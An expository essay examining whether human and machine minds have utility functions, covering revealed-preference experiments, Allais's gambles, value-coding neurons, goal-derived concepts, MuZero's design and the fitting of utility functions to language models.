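These comparisons can form chains. Her purchases pass the test if, whenever a chain leads from xᵢ to xⱼ, xᵢ costs at least as much as xⱼ at the prices she faced when she bought xⱼ. In 1967, the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases passes if and only if some utility function that favours having more fits all of them.

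Afriat also devised a score for how close a shopper comes to being consistent, based on how far we must shrink every budget to remove the contradictions. If we count only 80% of Maya's $10 each week, the basket she turned down no longer costs less than the reduced budget, so she no longer reveals a strict preference for either basket. Her score is 0.8, while a perfectly consistent shopper scores 1.

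The test assumes that tastes stay the same. If week 1 was cold and cold weather makes Maya want cake, a function that also depends on the weather could fit both purchases.

### Consistency in a large sample

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave this test to 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between a blue account and a red one, at an exchange rate that varied from round to round. In one example from the instructions, a person could have 20 points in blue and 41 in red, or 55.4 in blue and 17.6 in red. The computer then picked one account at random, and only the points in that account counted. At the end, it selected one round and paid €0.25 per point.

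Only 269 participants (22.8%) had no violations, though 534 (45.2%) scored above 0.95, a threshold economists sometimes treat as close enough. The average score was 0.881. Choi and colleagues compared this with 25,000 simulated participants who chose at random. The simulated participants averaged 0.659, and all of them had violations. The representation claim therefore held for nearly a quarter of the real participants on a test that random choosers always failed. It was false as stated for the rest, though many of them came close to passing.

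Participants who scored one standard deviation higher also tended to live in households with 15–19% more wealth, after Choi and colleagues adjusted for income, education and other differences. This is a correlation, but it barely changed when they added further controls, such as income in earlier years. The result suggests that consistency reflects something more lasting than how carefully someone used the mouse that day.

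Someone can pass the test without being an expected utility maximiser. Twenty-nine participants almost always put all their points in the same account. Someone who always chose blue, for example, would score 1, because their choices maximise the number of points in blue. But when blue is the more expensive account, they could choose red and get more points with the same 50% chance of receiving them. Since the accounts were equally likely to pay, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of every choice, with the accounts swapped, and tested the combined set. The average score fell to 0.733.

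### Allais's gambles

The French economist Maurice Allais tested expected utility more directly in 1953, with pairs of gambles that reveal violations of the independence axiom. In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tried a version with smaller prizes on 72 people. The prizes were imaginary sums in Israeli pounds. People chose between A and B, and then between C and D:

| Gamble | Chance of 2,500 | Chance of 2,400 | Chance of nothing | Chosen by |
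|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 66% | 1% | 18% |
| B | 0 | 100% | 0 | 82% |
| C | 33% | 0 | 67% | 83% |
| D | 0 | 34% | 66% | 17% |

Most people chose both B and C. Let the utility of winning nothing be 0. Preferring B to A then requires:

u(2,400) > 0.33 × u(2,500) + 0.66 × u(2,400)

Subtracting 0.66 × u(2,400) from both sides gives 0.34 × u(2,400) > 0.33 × u(2,500). But preferring C to D requires the opposite inequality, so no utilities for the three prizes fit both choices, whatever the person's attitude to risk.

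This refutes expected utility as a description of these people, but it doesn't refute fixed preferences. Someone can rank B above A and C above D without any cycle in their preferences. A utility function that scores each gamble as a whole still fits these choices, but the score isn't the probability-weighted average of the prizes' utilities.

### Choosing a bet and putting a price on it

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found a more troubling pattern in 1971. They offered 173 students pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a poor chance of a larger one. The students chose a bet from each pair, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of these students, 127 asked more for the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one.

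In a 1979 paper, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to make this effect go away. They suspected it came from flaws in the psychologists' experiments, such as a lack of real incentives. In one of their pairs, the safer bet had a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise lost $1, while the long shot had an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise lost $1.50. The two bets are worth almost the same on average, about $3.86 and $3.85. Some students received a fixed fee and others played for real money, but the reversals were no rarer among those who played for money.

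Suppose a student chooses the safer bet over the long shot, but prices the safer bet at $3.50 and the long shot at $5. If she considers each bet exactly as good as its price, she prefers the safer bet to the long shot and the long shot to $3.50, which she considers as good as the safer bet. No utility function over bets and money would fit this cycle of preferences.

She might instead have priced the long shot too high, perhaps because naming a sum of money draws attention to the $16. Her choices may then contain no cycle, but her answers still depend on how the question is asked. Economists also point out that the usual method of paying people to state honest prices works only if they obey independence, so some reversals may, like Allais's result, come from violating it. Either way, an observer can't infer one stable set of values from both answers. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that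 people construct preferences when asked for them.

### Changing the function or adding noise

Theorists have been changing utility functions to fit awkward choices since 1738, when Daniel Bernoulli discussed a game that pays $1 if a coin lands heads on the first toss, $2 if the first heads comes on the second, $4 on the third, and so on. The average prize is infinite:

½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 4 + … = ½ + ½ + ½ + …

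Yet people won't pay even $10 to play. Bernoulli proposed that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. If utility is the logarithm of the prize, for example, the game is worth only $2. But Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, object that a function curved enough to explain this choice doesn't generalise to people's other choices. If theorists have to replace the function for each new kind of gamble, it does little more than record the choices.

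Other changes are easier to test. Many of the Dutch participants seemed especially drawn to putting equal numbers of points in both accounts, which makes the payoff certain. A theory in which people compare what they get with a safe amount, and dislike falling short of it, explains this. The theory still implies consistent choices if the safe amount stays fixed, but choices can become inconsistent if it changes.

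Another explanation doesn't use utilities. The "priority heuristic", a rule that psychologists proposed for such choices, compares gambles on one feature at a time and stops at the first large difference. The worst outcomes of A and B are 0 and 2,400, so the rule selects B. C and D have the same worst outcome with almost the same probability, so the rule moves on to the best outcomes and selects C. The rule reproduces the common pattern in Allais's problem without averaging anything.

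Another way to keep a utility function is to add noise to the choice. *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* summarises decision field theory, in which a person's attention moves between the possible events until one action has built up enough support. Suppose action A gains 200 under event 1 and loses 200 under event 2, while B loses 500 under event 1 and gains 500 under event 2. If event 1 has a probability of 0.6, A's expected utility is 40 and B's is −100, so an expected utility maximiser always chooses A. But a person whose attention is on event 2 will be drawn to B.

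In a simplified version of the theory, each thought is about event 1 with a probability of 0.6 and counts as one point for A. Otherwise, it counts as one point for B. The person acts when one action leads by n points. The chance of choosing A is then:

0.6ⁿ / (0.6ⁿ + 0.4ⁿ)

This is 60% for a lead of one, 69% for two and 77% for three. The model therefore predicts that hasty people will be less consistent. It also predicts how long decisions take. Neither prediction follows from a utility function alone.

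If people had fixed preferences that satisfied expected utility, and made random mistakes equally often in both of Kahneman and Tversky's problems, the same share would pick the safer gamble in each. But 82% picked it in one problem and 17% in the other. To explain the difference, a theorist has to give up independence or assume that mistakes depend systematically on the gambles.

### Neurons that track the value of juice

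Choices can't reveal whether a person calculates utilities or only behaves as if they do. The economist Milton Friedman compared people to a billiards player who makes excellent shots without doing any geometry. Neuroscientists have looked for the calculation itself, mainly in the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region just above the eyes.

In *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value* (2006), Padoa-Schioppa and Assad recorded 931 cells in the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys as they chose between different amounts of two juices. In one session, a monkey's choices implied that one unit of juice A was worth 4.1 units of juice B.

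Some neurons tracked the value of one of the juices on offer. Others tracked the value of the juice the monkey chose, so they would respond about as strongly to one unit of A as to four of B. These responses didn't depend on which side of the screen an offer appeared or on the movement the monkey made to choose it. A third group tracked which juice the monkey chose, whatever its value, so even this small part of the brain represents more than value.

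In economics, an option's value should also stay the same when the alternatives change. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007) tested this in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant* by offering three juices in pairs. They found that a neuron's response to a juice typically didn't depend on the other juice in the pair.

Recordings show only that neurons and choices vary together, so other researchers interfered with the neurons. In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, weak electrical stimulation disrupted the comparison between juices without altering the value of each offer. But *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports that switching off the middle part of the region in rats didn't change their choices. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021) argue in *Is the core function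 of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values* that animals don't need the region for simple choices between things whose value they have already experienced. The neurons can probably influence some choices, but animals seem able to make others without them.

### The case against stored values

Hayden and Niv doubt that the brain normally stores economic values, meaning a single number for how much each item is worth on a scale that applies to every kind of good. They accept that the brain may calculate such numbers when it needs to, but doubt that it usually chooses this way. For example, a thirsty person can tell that an orange would help more than a car without calculating what either is worth.

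Their main objection to the recordings is that many other things vary with value. A monkey pays more attention to a better juice and reaches for it more vigorously, so a neuron that tracks attention or vigour would look like one that tracks value. A neuron might also respond to the identity of a juice, and with only three juices, some of these neurons will happen to fire most for the best and least for the worst. In the same region, other neurons fire less as value rises, and most show no relationship with value.

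The identity explanation doesn't easily account for one older finding. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025) describes how neurons in this region respond to an odour associated with a juice, and respond less once the animal has drunk as much of that juice as it wants, even though the juice is the same. But a full animal also pays less attention, so this finding doesn't rule out the other explanations.

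Hayden and Niv also cite a 1999 experiment in which neurons responded weakly to an option when the alternative was better, and strongly to the same option when the alternative was worse. These responses look more like a record of which option the monkey preferred than a value that could have produced the preference. In Padoa-Schioppa and Assad's three-juice experiment, responses to an option did not depend on the alternative, but Hayden and Niv think most of the evidence suggests that they do.

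They propose a more demanding test. If neurons represent amounts of value, two offers of 0.05 ml of juice together should produce the same activity as a single offer of 0.10 ml, even when the monkey has never seen that combination. As far as they knew in 2021, nobody had tried this. They also suggest making monkeys prefer an option without changing the reward, for instance by drawing attention to it. The activity of a neuron that represents value should then stay the same while the preference changes. They acknowledge that this second test is difficult to interpret, because researchers infer value from preferences and so have no independent way of knowing that the value didn't change.

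Their alternative is that the brain learns a policy directly. In one reinforcement learning method, a "critic" predicts the reward to expect in each situation, and an "actor" becomes more likely to repeat actions that turn out better than predicted. Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor's final weights might be 0, 0, 1 and 0. It always chooses an action with the largest reward, but the weights don't show that the second action is better than the first, or that the fourth is as good as the third. The learning signals that Haas takes as evidence of valuation could be training a policy like this.

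In a 2015 experiment that Hayden and Niv describe, people learned which of two options won more often, and which of two others lost less often. When they then had to choose between the worse winning option and the better losing one, they tended to pick the losing one. This makes sense if they had learned to favour one option in each pair and avoid the other, but not if they had learned what each option was worth. They might instead have learned each option's value relative to the other in its pair, but such values would not be comparable across all goods.

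*Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) replies that switching to policy-learning models doesn't remove the need to represent value. For example, the actor learns from the critic's predictions, which are values. But they are values of situations, not of individual options, so the monkey can't be comparing them when it chooses between two juices.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values* (Perkins and Rich, 2025) reports an experiment in which monkeys were given options with several attributes, each shown as a separate cue. The researchers tracked where the monkeys looked and found that neurons responded to the value of the attribute being looked at, independently of that option's other attributes. This is much as if someone choosing between two flats compared the rents and then the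 locations, without first giving each flat a total score. In *Compare first, evaluate later*, Hayden (2025) welcomed the result as a challenge to the field's central assumption. He was already a leading critic of that assumption, so his commentary isn't an independent assessment.

Evidence on the other side comes from the amygdala, a deeper structure involved in emotion and reward. In *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom*, Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo (2026) tested the continuity axiom on two macaques. For each monkey, they found the mixture of a better and a worse gamble that it considered as good as one in the middle, much as Maya considered a 70:30 gamble between Athens and Cardiff as good as Bergen. Neurons in the amygdala responded equally to options the monkey considered equally good. The result is impressive because the neurons matched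 each animal's own trade-off between the size of a reward and its probability. But continuity is only one of the four axioms, and Allais's gambles violate a different one.

The dispute is still open. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (2026) describes the support for a common scale as broad and convergent. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026) treats the three types of neuron from the juice experiments as established. Even *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, a review that questions the common scale, mentions brain activity that tracks the rate at which people trade money for the sight of attractive faces. The brain probably puts some very different rewards on one scale in some tasks, but nobody has shown that it does so for everything a person cares about, as a utility function for a whole mind would require.

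### Whether the model is worth using

The argument in Kaj Sotala's *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* doesn't depend on how this dispute ends. Infinitely many models could describe a person's preferences, so he asks which is most useful and least likely to mislead. He quotes the philosopher Tim van Gelder, who complained that utility theories don't explain where utilities come from, why they change over time, or what happens while someone hesitates. Decision field theory helps explain the hesitation, but Sotala points out that the version he summarises still assumes that an outcome, once it arrives, always has the same value to the person.

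A commenter replied that economists predict behaviour quite well with simple utility functions, for example that people will buy less of something when its price rises. Sotala agreed that the model is sometimes useful. But the example is weak evidence for utility, because the economist Gary Becker showed in 1962 that people who choose at random would do the same. Someone who spends a random share of $10 on coffee buys five cups on average at $1 and two and a half at $2, because the same money buys half as much.

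Another commenter wondered why nobody gets rich by exploiting people's inconsistent preferences. His answer was that most people refuse clever-looking bets because they suspect a trick. If so, people avoid money pumps without having the consistent preferences that money-pump arguments are used to defend.

A more radical view is that there is no underlying preference to model. Suppose a man wears a seat belt on every journey and smokes twenty cigarettes a day. One could infer that he badly wants to stay alive and smokes against his true preference, or that he doesn't mind dying and wears the belt out of habit. Both inferences assume that his mind contains a single weight for staying alive, which all his decisions use. Perhaps getting into a car triggers one response and a craving triggers another, and "his preference" is just a summary of what he tends to do, so it can't also explain why he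 does it.

This view can easily explain preference reversals, since choosing and pricing are different situations and might trigger different responses. The 269 Dutch participants who made 25 choices from unfamiliar budgets without a single contradiction seem harder to explain, but Choi and colleagues note that people can achieve this by following a simple rule. For example, someone who always puts the same number of points in both accounts, which only requires finding the middle, scores a perfect 1 for consistency.

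## Experiments on how goals shape concepts

Before Maya could choose between coffee and cake, she had to sort what the café sold into kinds. Her goals might affect this sorting as well as her choice. If so, concepts depend on what a mind wants. This claim is much weaker than the claim that concepts are utility functions, and experiments can test at least part of it.

### Concepts as tools

The strongest version of the proposal is that the best way to construct a concept is the one most useful for the agent's goals. Sotala (2019), in *Concept Safety*, suggests thinking of concepts and ontologies as "tools for achieving our values". On this view, a gardener who divides plants into crops and weeds isn't making a mistake about botany, because the division helps her decide what to pull up.

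Sotala had earlier emphasised a different influence on concepts, the mechanisms that produce them. In *Concept learning for safe autonomous AI* (2015), he reviews evidence that the human brain generates its concepts with a fairly limited set of rules and mechanisms, and suggests that machines with similar mechanisms might learn similar concepts, including fuzzy ones such as *well-being*. If he is right, people could share most of their concepts because their brains work alike, even when they want different things. Goals could still shape concepts as one input to a shared mechanism, but the more the mechanism contributes, the less concepts should vary with goals.

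*Conceptualization for intended action* (Kaipainen, Hautamäki and Parthemore, 2023) turns the comparison with tools into a model. An agent forms an intention, estimates how useful the available concepts would be for carrying it out, acts, and then keeps or adjusts its concepts depending on what happened. The cycle repeats throughout the agent's life. Every concept in this model has a utility, but the concept is distinct from its utility, just as a hammer is distinct from a carpenter's rating of it.

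Kaipainen and colleagues admit that the theory they build on, which describes concepts geometrically, can't yet be tested empirically. They say that enough evidence of concepts that never change would count against their own version. Evidence that concepts do change would be less informative, because people also revise their concepts when they learn new facts.

### Categories made for a purpose

*Ad hoc categories* (1983), by the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, studies categories that people put together to achieve a goal. One example is things to save from a burning house, which can include children, a dog, a stereo and a blanket, though these don't otherwise seem to belong together. Barsalou calls a category ad hoc if it cuts across the usual similarities between things and if most people rarely think of it.

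Psychologists already knew that some examples of common categories are better than others. A chair is a more typical piece of furniture than a bookcase. To test whether ad hoc categories also have better and worse examples, Barsalou gave 12 students short stories about people with goals. In one, a man has double-crossed the Mafia in Las Vegas and needs to avoid being killed. His options range from moving to the mountains of South America to staying where he is. The students circled the options that counted as ways to escape, then ranked all six from the best example to the worst. Their agreement on the rankings averaged 0.87 across eight categories, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

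Some of the lists included doubtful cases, such as moving to Reno. The students disagreed more about which options on these lists belonged to the category, but they agreed about the ranking as much as they did for the other lists. So people can agree on a ranking without agreeing on where the category ends, like Asha and Tom, who ranked three bridges the same way but disagreed about which were safe.

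Barsalou then compared nine ad hoc categories with nine common ones, such as *fruit* and *furniture*. When 12 students rated how typical various examples were, the correlation between two students' ratings averaged 0.56 for the ad hoc categories and 0.50 for the common ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. But when 20 students each named the first four examples that came to mind, they produced an average of 37 different examples for each ad hoc category and about 20 for each common one. Barsalou infers that people have common categories ready in memory and construct ad hoc ones when they need them.

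These results are weaker evidence about goals than they first appear. Five of the nine ad hoc categories in the comparison, such as *things that have a smell* and *things that can float*, don't serve any particular purpose. The ratings therefore show that people can rank the members of an unfamiliar category, whether or not the category serves a goal. To work out what would be good for Roy, the students also had to understand his goal of hiding from the Mafia, but they didn't have to share it.

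The encyclopedia article *Ad Hoc Categories* (Barsalou, 2026) describes how people build such a category. Someone in Glasgow who wants a holiday starts with a general plan for a trip, which has slots for a destination, transport and luggage. She limits the destination slot to places she can reach by train and adds something to optimise, such as making as few stops as possible. The resulting category might contain Inverness, London, Brussels and Paris.

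With enough use, a category like this can become permanent and get its own word. Barsalou's example is *food*, which includes some plants, some animals and some manufactured things but leaves out many others. So goals can produce lasting concepts as well as temporary lists. But the traveller in Glasgow started with the concepts *train* and *destination*. Barsalou's process combines and restricts existing concepts, so it can't explain where all of them came from.

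### Closeness to an ideal

In common categories, typical members tend to be those that most resemble the other members. A dog is a more typical mammal than a dolphin because it shares more features with other mammals. Barsalou found in 1985 that closeness to an ideal, not this resemblance, predicted which members people considered typical in goal-derived categories, such as *foods to eat on a diet*. An ideal is a feature that would best serve the category's goal, even if few or no members have it. For diet foods, the ideal is zero calories.

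Suppose a dieter's usual foods are celery (10 calories a serving), salad (60), soup (80) and yoghurt (90). They average 60 calories, so salad is the most representative. But celery is closest to zero calories, so it should seem the best example of a diet food.

This is about as close as the psychology comes to finding a utility function in a concept, since the typicality score, like a utility, rises as a food serves the goal better. Barsalou also cites research in which consumers found products more desirable the closer they were to the ideal for their category. However, things also become more typical of a goal-derived category when people use them more often for that purpose. Celery has the same number of calories however many dieters eat it, so typicality measures something besides how well a food serves the goal. And a customer who has no interest in dieting can agree that celery is a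 better diet food than cheesecake and then order the cheesecake, because her score for celery reflects the goal in the category's name, while her order reflects her own utility function.

Ideals affect common categories too. Tree experts rely more on ideals than on averages when judging how good an example a tree is, and Barsalou notes that these ideals differ between cultural groups. He takes such findings to suggest that all categories support the pursuit of goals. A preference for extreme examples over average ones isn't enough to show this, though it may be true. The best example of a disaster is presumably a terrible one, but terrible disasters serve few people's goals.

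### The same examples with and without a purpose

A more direct test is to show people identical examples and vary only what they know about the category's purpose. Wisniewski (1989) did this with 24 University of Illinois students in *Learning From Examples*. The students had 12 seconds to study each card, which described an object from one of a pair of made-up categories with nonsense names. One group just had to learn to tell the categories apart. The other group's cards also stated what each category was for, such as killing bugs or wallpapering.

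Wisniewski chose the features so that the best clues to a category were often irrelevant to its purpose. Eighty percent of the bug killers were made in Florida and none of the wallpapering products were, so being made in Florida was an excellent clue, though it has nothing to do with killing bugs. Containing poison is important for killing bugs, but it was useless as a clue because 80% of the products in each category contained it.

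The students then classified new objects. The most revealing were mixtures. One was stored in a garage and manufactured in Florida, like a bug killer, but it contained a sticky substance and was sprayed on walls. Two of its features were clues that it was a bug killer, and only one, being sprayed on walls, was a clue that it was for wallpapering. The students rated each object on a seven-point scale. In the averages below, 7 means complete confidence in the category with more clues, and 4 means undecided:

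| New object | Students told the purpose | Students not told |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant clues from one category, relevant features from the other | 4.00 | 5.02 |
| Relevant features only | 6.16 | 5.93 |
| Irrelevant clues only | 6.04 | 6.36 |
| All five features of one category | 6.43 | 6.54 |

Students who didn't know the purpose leaned towards the category with more clues, while those who knew it were undecided on average. The second group gave lower ratings to all 24 mixed objects, so the effect didn't come from one odd item. Both groups classified the other objects confidently and in the same way, so knowing the purpose didn't give students a wholly different concept. The purpose made some features count for more, and this made a large difference only when the features conflicted.

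The students had no bugs to kill, however. They learned a fact about what the objects were for, and Wisniewski thinks they combined it with what they already knew, such as that poison kills animals and insects live on plants. The groups therefore differed in what they believed, not in what they wanted. To test the effect of desires, an experimenter could tell everyone the same facts, then pay some people to find products that kill bugs and others to find products that are safe around a baby. If the two groups still classified new products differently after the payments stopped, wanting different things would have changed their concepts.

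### Goals in scientific concepts

De Benedetto (2024), in *Theoretical concepts as goal-derived concepts*, argues that goals also shape some of the most abstract concepts in science, including *force*, *gene* and *hardness*. He says philosophers of science long assumed that these concepts work like *dog*, which has a stable content and mainly serves to represent things that share certain properties. He thinks they are more like *things to take on vacation*, whose members can be as different as skis and sun cream.

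One of De Benedetto's reasons is that a scientific term can mean different things in different parts of the same science. To test hardness, for example, a mineralogist may see which of two stones scratches the other, while an engineer may press a point into metal and measure the dent. His other reason is that scientists have repeatedly changed their descriptions of genes, electrons and temperature, but according to the studies he cites, what they wanted each concept to do stayed the same. In that case, the goal would be what makes it the same concept throughout its history.

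De Benedetto's evidence consists of philosophers' interpretations of episodes in science, so it lacks the controls of Wisniewski's experiment. It's also unclear how far his argument applies to individual minds. The goals are mostly ones that a scientific community shares, such as explaining how offspring inherit traits. A geneticist who wants to cure a disease and one who wants to become rich can work with the same concept of a gene. If he is right, the concept depends on what scientists need it to do, and people with very different utility functions can need it to do the same thing.

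### Regularities that different minds would share

Many categories stand out without any particular goal. Animals with feathers usually fly and build nests, and they don't have gills. A hunter, a birdwatcher and an engineer trying to prevent bird strikes on aircraft have different goals, but all of them can use the fact that these features go together. Barsalou accepts this, and says that a robin, a pigeon and a hawk obviously belong together even when no context draws attention to what they share.

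*Natural abstractions* summarizes one line of research on this idea, which aims for a theory of how systems learn concepts and how one collection of concepts can be translated into another. Wentworth and Lorell have given the idea a mathematical form called a natural latent. For example, let the latent variable Λ be the species of a bird, which we infer from separate observations x₁, …, xₙ, such as its song, plumage and eggs. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions.

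First, once we know the species, the observations tell us nothing more about each other:

P(x₁, …, xₙ | Λ) = P(x₁ | Λ) × … × P(xₙ | Λ)

Second, we could still work out the species if any one of the observations were missing. Real species meet both conditions only approximately. Knowing that a bird is a robin tells us roughly what its eggs look like, and hearing it sing adds little. We can also recognise a robin without hearing it.

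If two minds have latents that meet these conditions exactly, those latents must match. In a case with just two observations, song and plumage, suppose the hunter has a latent H and the birdwatcher a latent B. By the second condition, the birdwatcher can work out B from the song alone or from the plumage alone. If B could still vary once H was fixed, the song would reveal B, and B would reveal something about the plumage. But by the first condition, the song reveals nothing more about the plumage once H is fixed. So H determines B, and by the same argument, B determines H. The hunter and the birdwatcher therefore divide the birds in the same way, whatever each of them wants.

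The proof does assume that both of them consider the same observations and assign them the same probabilities. Goals can make a difference here because they affect what people pay attention to. When the cook and the botanist group tomatoes differently, the cook may be attending to flavour and the botanist to seeds, but both can recognise a tomato.

Some useful categories, such as things to save from a fire, don't meet the conditions. Within that category, having fur and having a heartbeat still go together, so knowing that something belongs to it doesn't make its other features independent. The proof also doesn't show how many human concepts come close to being natural latents. To find out, researchers would have to measure the concepts of people who have seen the same things but have different goals, or compare the representations inside separately trained machines.

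### Boundaries drawn to suit one's wishes

Another forum writer, Zack Davis, argues that people who draw a category's boundary to suit their wishes make the category worse for prediction. Suppose a forager has 100 safe mushrooms and calls them *edible*. He wants a bigger harvest, so he stretches the word to include 25 poisonous ones that look similar. He now has 125 "edible" mushrooms, but the chance that a mushroom with this label is safe has fallen from 100% to 80%.

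The argument doesn't rule out goal-derived categories. *Edible* is one, since the forager distinguishes safe mushrooms from poisonous ones only because people want to eat them. Their goals explain why he asks whether a mushroom is safe, but the answer depends on the mushroom. The proposal that the best concepts are the most useful ones is plausible if "useful" means that a concept helps someone achieve a goal, but not if it means that using the concept is pleasant.

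Categories have uses besides prediction, though. A law that treats everyone as an adult from the age of 18 is a poor guide to who is mature, but courts can apply it easily and everyone knows in advance where they stand. Davis's argument identifies the drawback of such a boundary, which is that "legally an adult" is less informative about someone's maturity than a category based on maturity would be, but it doesn't show that this drawback outweighs the benefits.

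### Influence without identity

The experiments show that people can build new categories around a goal, and that knowing the purpose of an unfamiliar category changes which of its features matter to them. They don't show that changing someone's goals alters a concept they already have, such as *bird*. That may well happen, especially to people who spend years on one pursuit, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

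Even if goals strongly influenced concepts, the two would still be separate things. Concepts also influence goals. Someone who has enjoyed playing with kittens will probably expect to like puppies too, because she thinks of both as young animals. *Natural abstractions* describes a plan that relies on this separation. Researchers would look inside an AI system for parts that work like a utility function and replace them with its users' values, expressed in concepts the system already has. If the concepts were the utility function, replacing it would also remove the concepts needed to express those values.

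Someone can use the concept *things to save from a fire* without sharing the goal behind it, just as the doctor could diagnose plague without caring about it. An insurance investigator may notice that the owners of a house moved their photograph albums, jewellery and dog out the day before it burnt down, and work out that they started the fire.

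## Evidence from machines that were built or trained

Critics of utility functions often ask for engineering results instead of arguments about what a mind is. In one forum exchange, a defender claimed that agents based on utility functions work well in the real world. His opponent, who had attended a symposium with people who built practical AI systems, reported that they generally don't use utility-based designs, except as a small part of a larger mechanism. The defender replied that nearly all recent machine-learning systems, including a DeepMind program that plays Atari games, learn by optimising an objective function.

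Both can be right, because the defender was talking about how engineers train a system and his opponent was talking about what the trained system contains. Another critic argued that in a neural network, "utility function" could only mean an aspect of the network's functioning entangled with all the others. He thought only older, hand-written symbolic programs could have a utility function that someone could take out and reprogram.

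### The parts of a game-playing program

MuZero, which DeepMind described in 2019, learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games. Its objective in chess is simple: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The rest of the program has four main parts:

- a network that turns the board into an internal summary of the position
- a learned model that predicts how each move would change this summary
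- a network that estimates how promising each move is and what the final score will be
- a search that uses these predictions to explore possible continuations before each move

At each step, the search explores the move with the highest value of this expression, slightly simplified here:

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average score the program has estimated for the move, P is the probability the network first gave it, n is the number of times the search has explored it, and N is the total for all moves. The number c sets how strongly the search favours less-explored moves. Suppose c is 1 and the search has explored one move eight times and another once. If the first has Q = 0.5 and P = 0.6, it gets 0.5 + 0.6 × 3/9 = 0.7. If the second has Q = 0.4 and P = 0.3, it gets 0.4 + 0.3 × 3/2 = 0.85, so the search explores it next even though its average score is lower.

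If the objective were deleted after training, MuZero would play exactly the same chess but couldn't learn from new games. Its play wouldn't change because its search relies on the network's estimates, even for positions where the game is over. The objective couldn't choose a move on its own, because it consists of only three numbers, the values of a win, a draw and a loss.

The network's estimate of the final score, which a defender could call the real utility function, is partly a forecast. If there are no draws, an estimate of 0.6 is a forecast of winning 80% of games from that position and losing 20%. A stronger program with the same objective might estimate 0.2 for the same position. Haas distinguishes reward from value in this way, and the estimate is a value, which depends partly on beliefs. To plan ahead with the estimate, MuZero also needs its learned model to supply the positions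 to evaluate.

### Utility as the designer's measure

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian place the utility function outside the agent altogether. It scores everything that happens in the environment, and the value of an agent f in an environment E is the score of the history it produces:

V(f, E) = U(effects(f, E))

The function defines the problem the designer has to solve. Some agents may represent it explicitly, but Russell and Subramanian write that "this is by no means required."

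One of their examples is a machine that reads addresses and sends letters to the right bins. It has to act before the next letter arrives, or it will jam. Suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten seconds, and the machine can use three rules for reading an address. Rule 1 takes 2 seconds and gives an answer worth 0.2 on average, rule 2 takes 5 seconds and is worth 0.5, and rule 3 takes 7 seconds and is worth 0.7. The machine acts on the best answer it has when the letter arrives:

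| Program | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Rule 3 only | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
| Rule 2 only | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Rules 1, 2 and 3 in order | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25 |

The best score for any program made from these rules is 0.25, and two different programs achieve it. If the next letter arrives after four seconds, the program with all three rules has a poor answer, while the program with only rule 2 has no answer. The two programs score equally under the utility function, and neither has to calculate its own expected utility.

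The best program also depends on the hardware. A chess program that searched every line to the end of the game would find the best move, but on any real computer it would run out of time. Russell and Subramanian therefore look for the program that performs best on a given machine. Their approach shows why a utility function can be useful to engineers without being part of what they build. It doesn't settle whether people have utility functions, since nobody designed people to a specification.

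### Rewards and what a trained system wants

After a language model learns to continue text, engineers usually train it further using people's judgements. People compare pairs of answers, and the engineers train a separate "reward model" to predict which answer people will prefer. The engineers then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The finished language model can answer questions without the reward model. *Utility Engineering* cautions against confusing the reward model with the language model's own values.

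A reward also doesn't determine what a system learns to pursue. Suppose engineers reward a delivery robot for reaching the post room, which has the only red door in the building. The robot could learn to go to the post room or to go to red doors. In this building, both policies earn the same reward, and any measure of goal-directedness would give both goals the same score. To find out which goal the robot learned, the engineers have to test it where the two goals lead to different choices, for example after painting another door red.

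### Fitting a utility function to a language model

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues measured the choices of language models in *Utility Engineering*. They described 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and had each model choose between two at a time by answering A or B. They usually repeated each prompt ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options. Comparing every outcome with every other would take 124,750 pairs, so they used a procedure that selected the most informative pairs.

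They then fitted a utility function that allows for noise. The utility of each outcome varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Φ converts the result into a probability. If the means are 1.5 and 0.5 and both variances are 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

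The researchers tested the fitted utilities on comparisons they hadn't used for the fit. The main text lists 18 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and 5 proprietary ones, but an appendix lists 28 open-weight models. They ranged from models with half a billion parameters to Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the utilities predicted choices more accurately for larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes contained a cycle. Random choices would produce cycles in 25% of triples, so this is strong evidence of order, much like the comparison between the Dutch participants and random choosers.

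Mazeika and colleagues also looked for utilities inside the networks. They trained a linear probe, a simple formula, to predict an outcome's utility from the network's internal activity, and its predictions were more accurate for larger models. So the activity contains enough information to reconstruct the ranking. But a probe can find information that the network doesn't use, so this doesn't show that the network chooses by comparing utilities.

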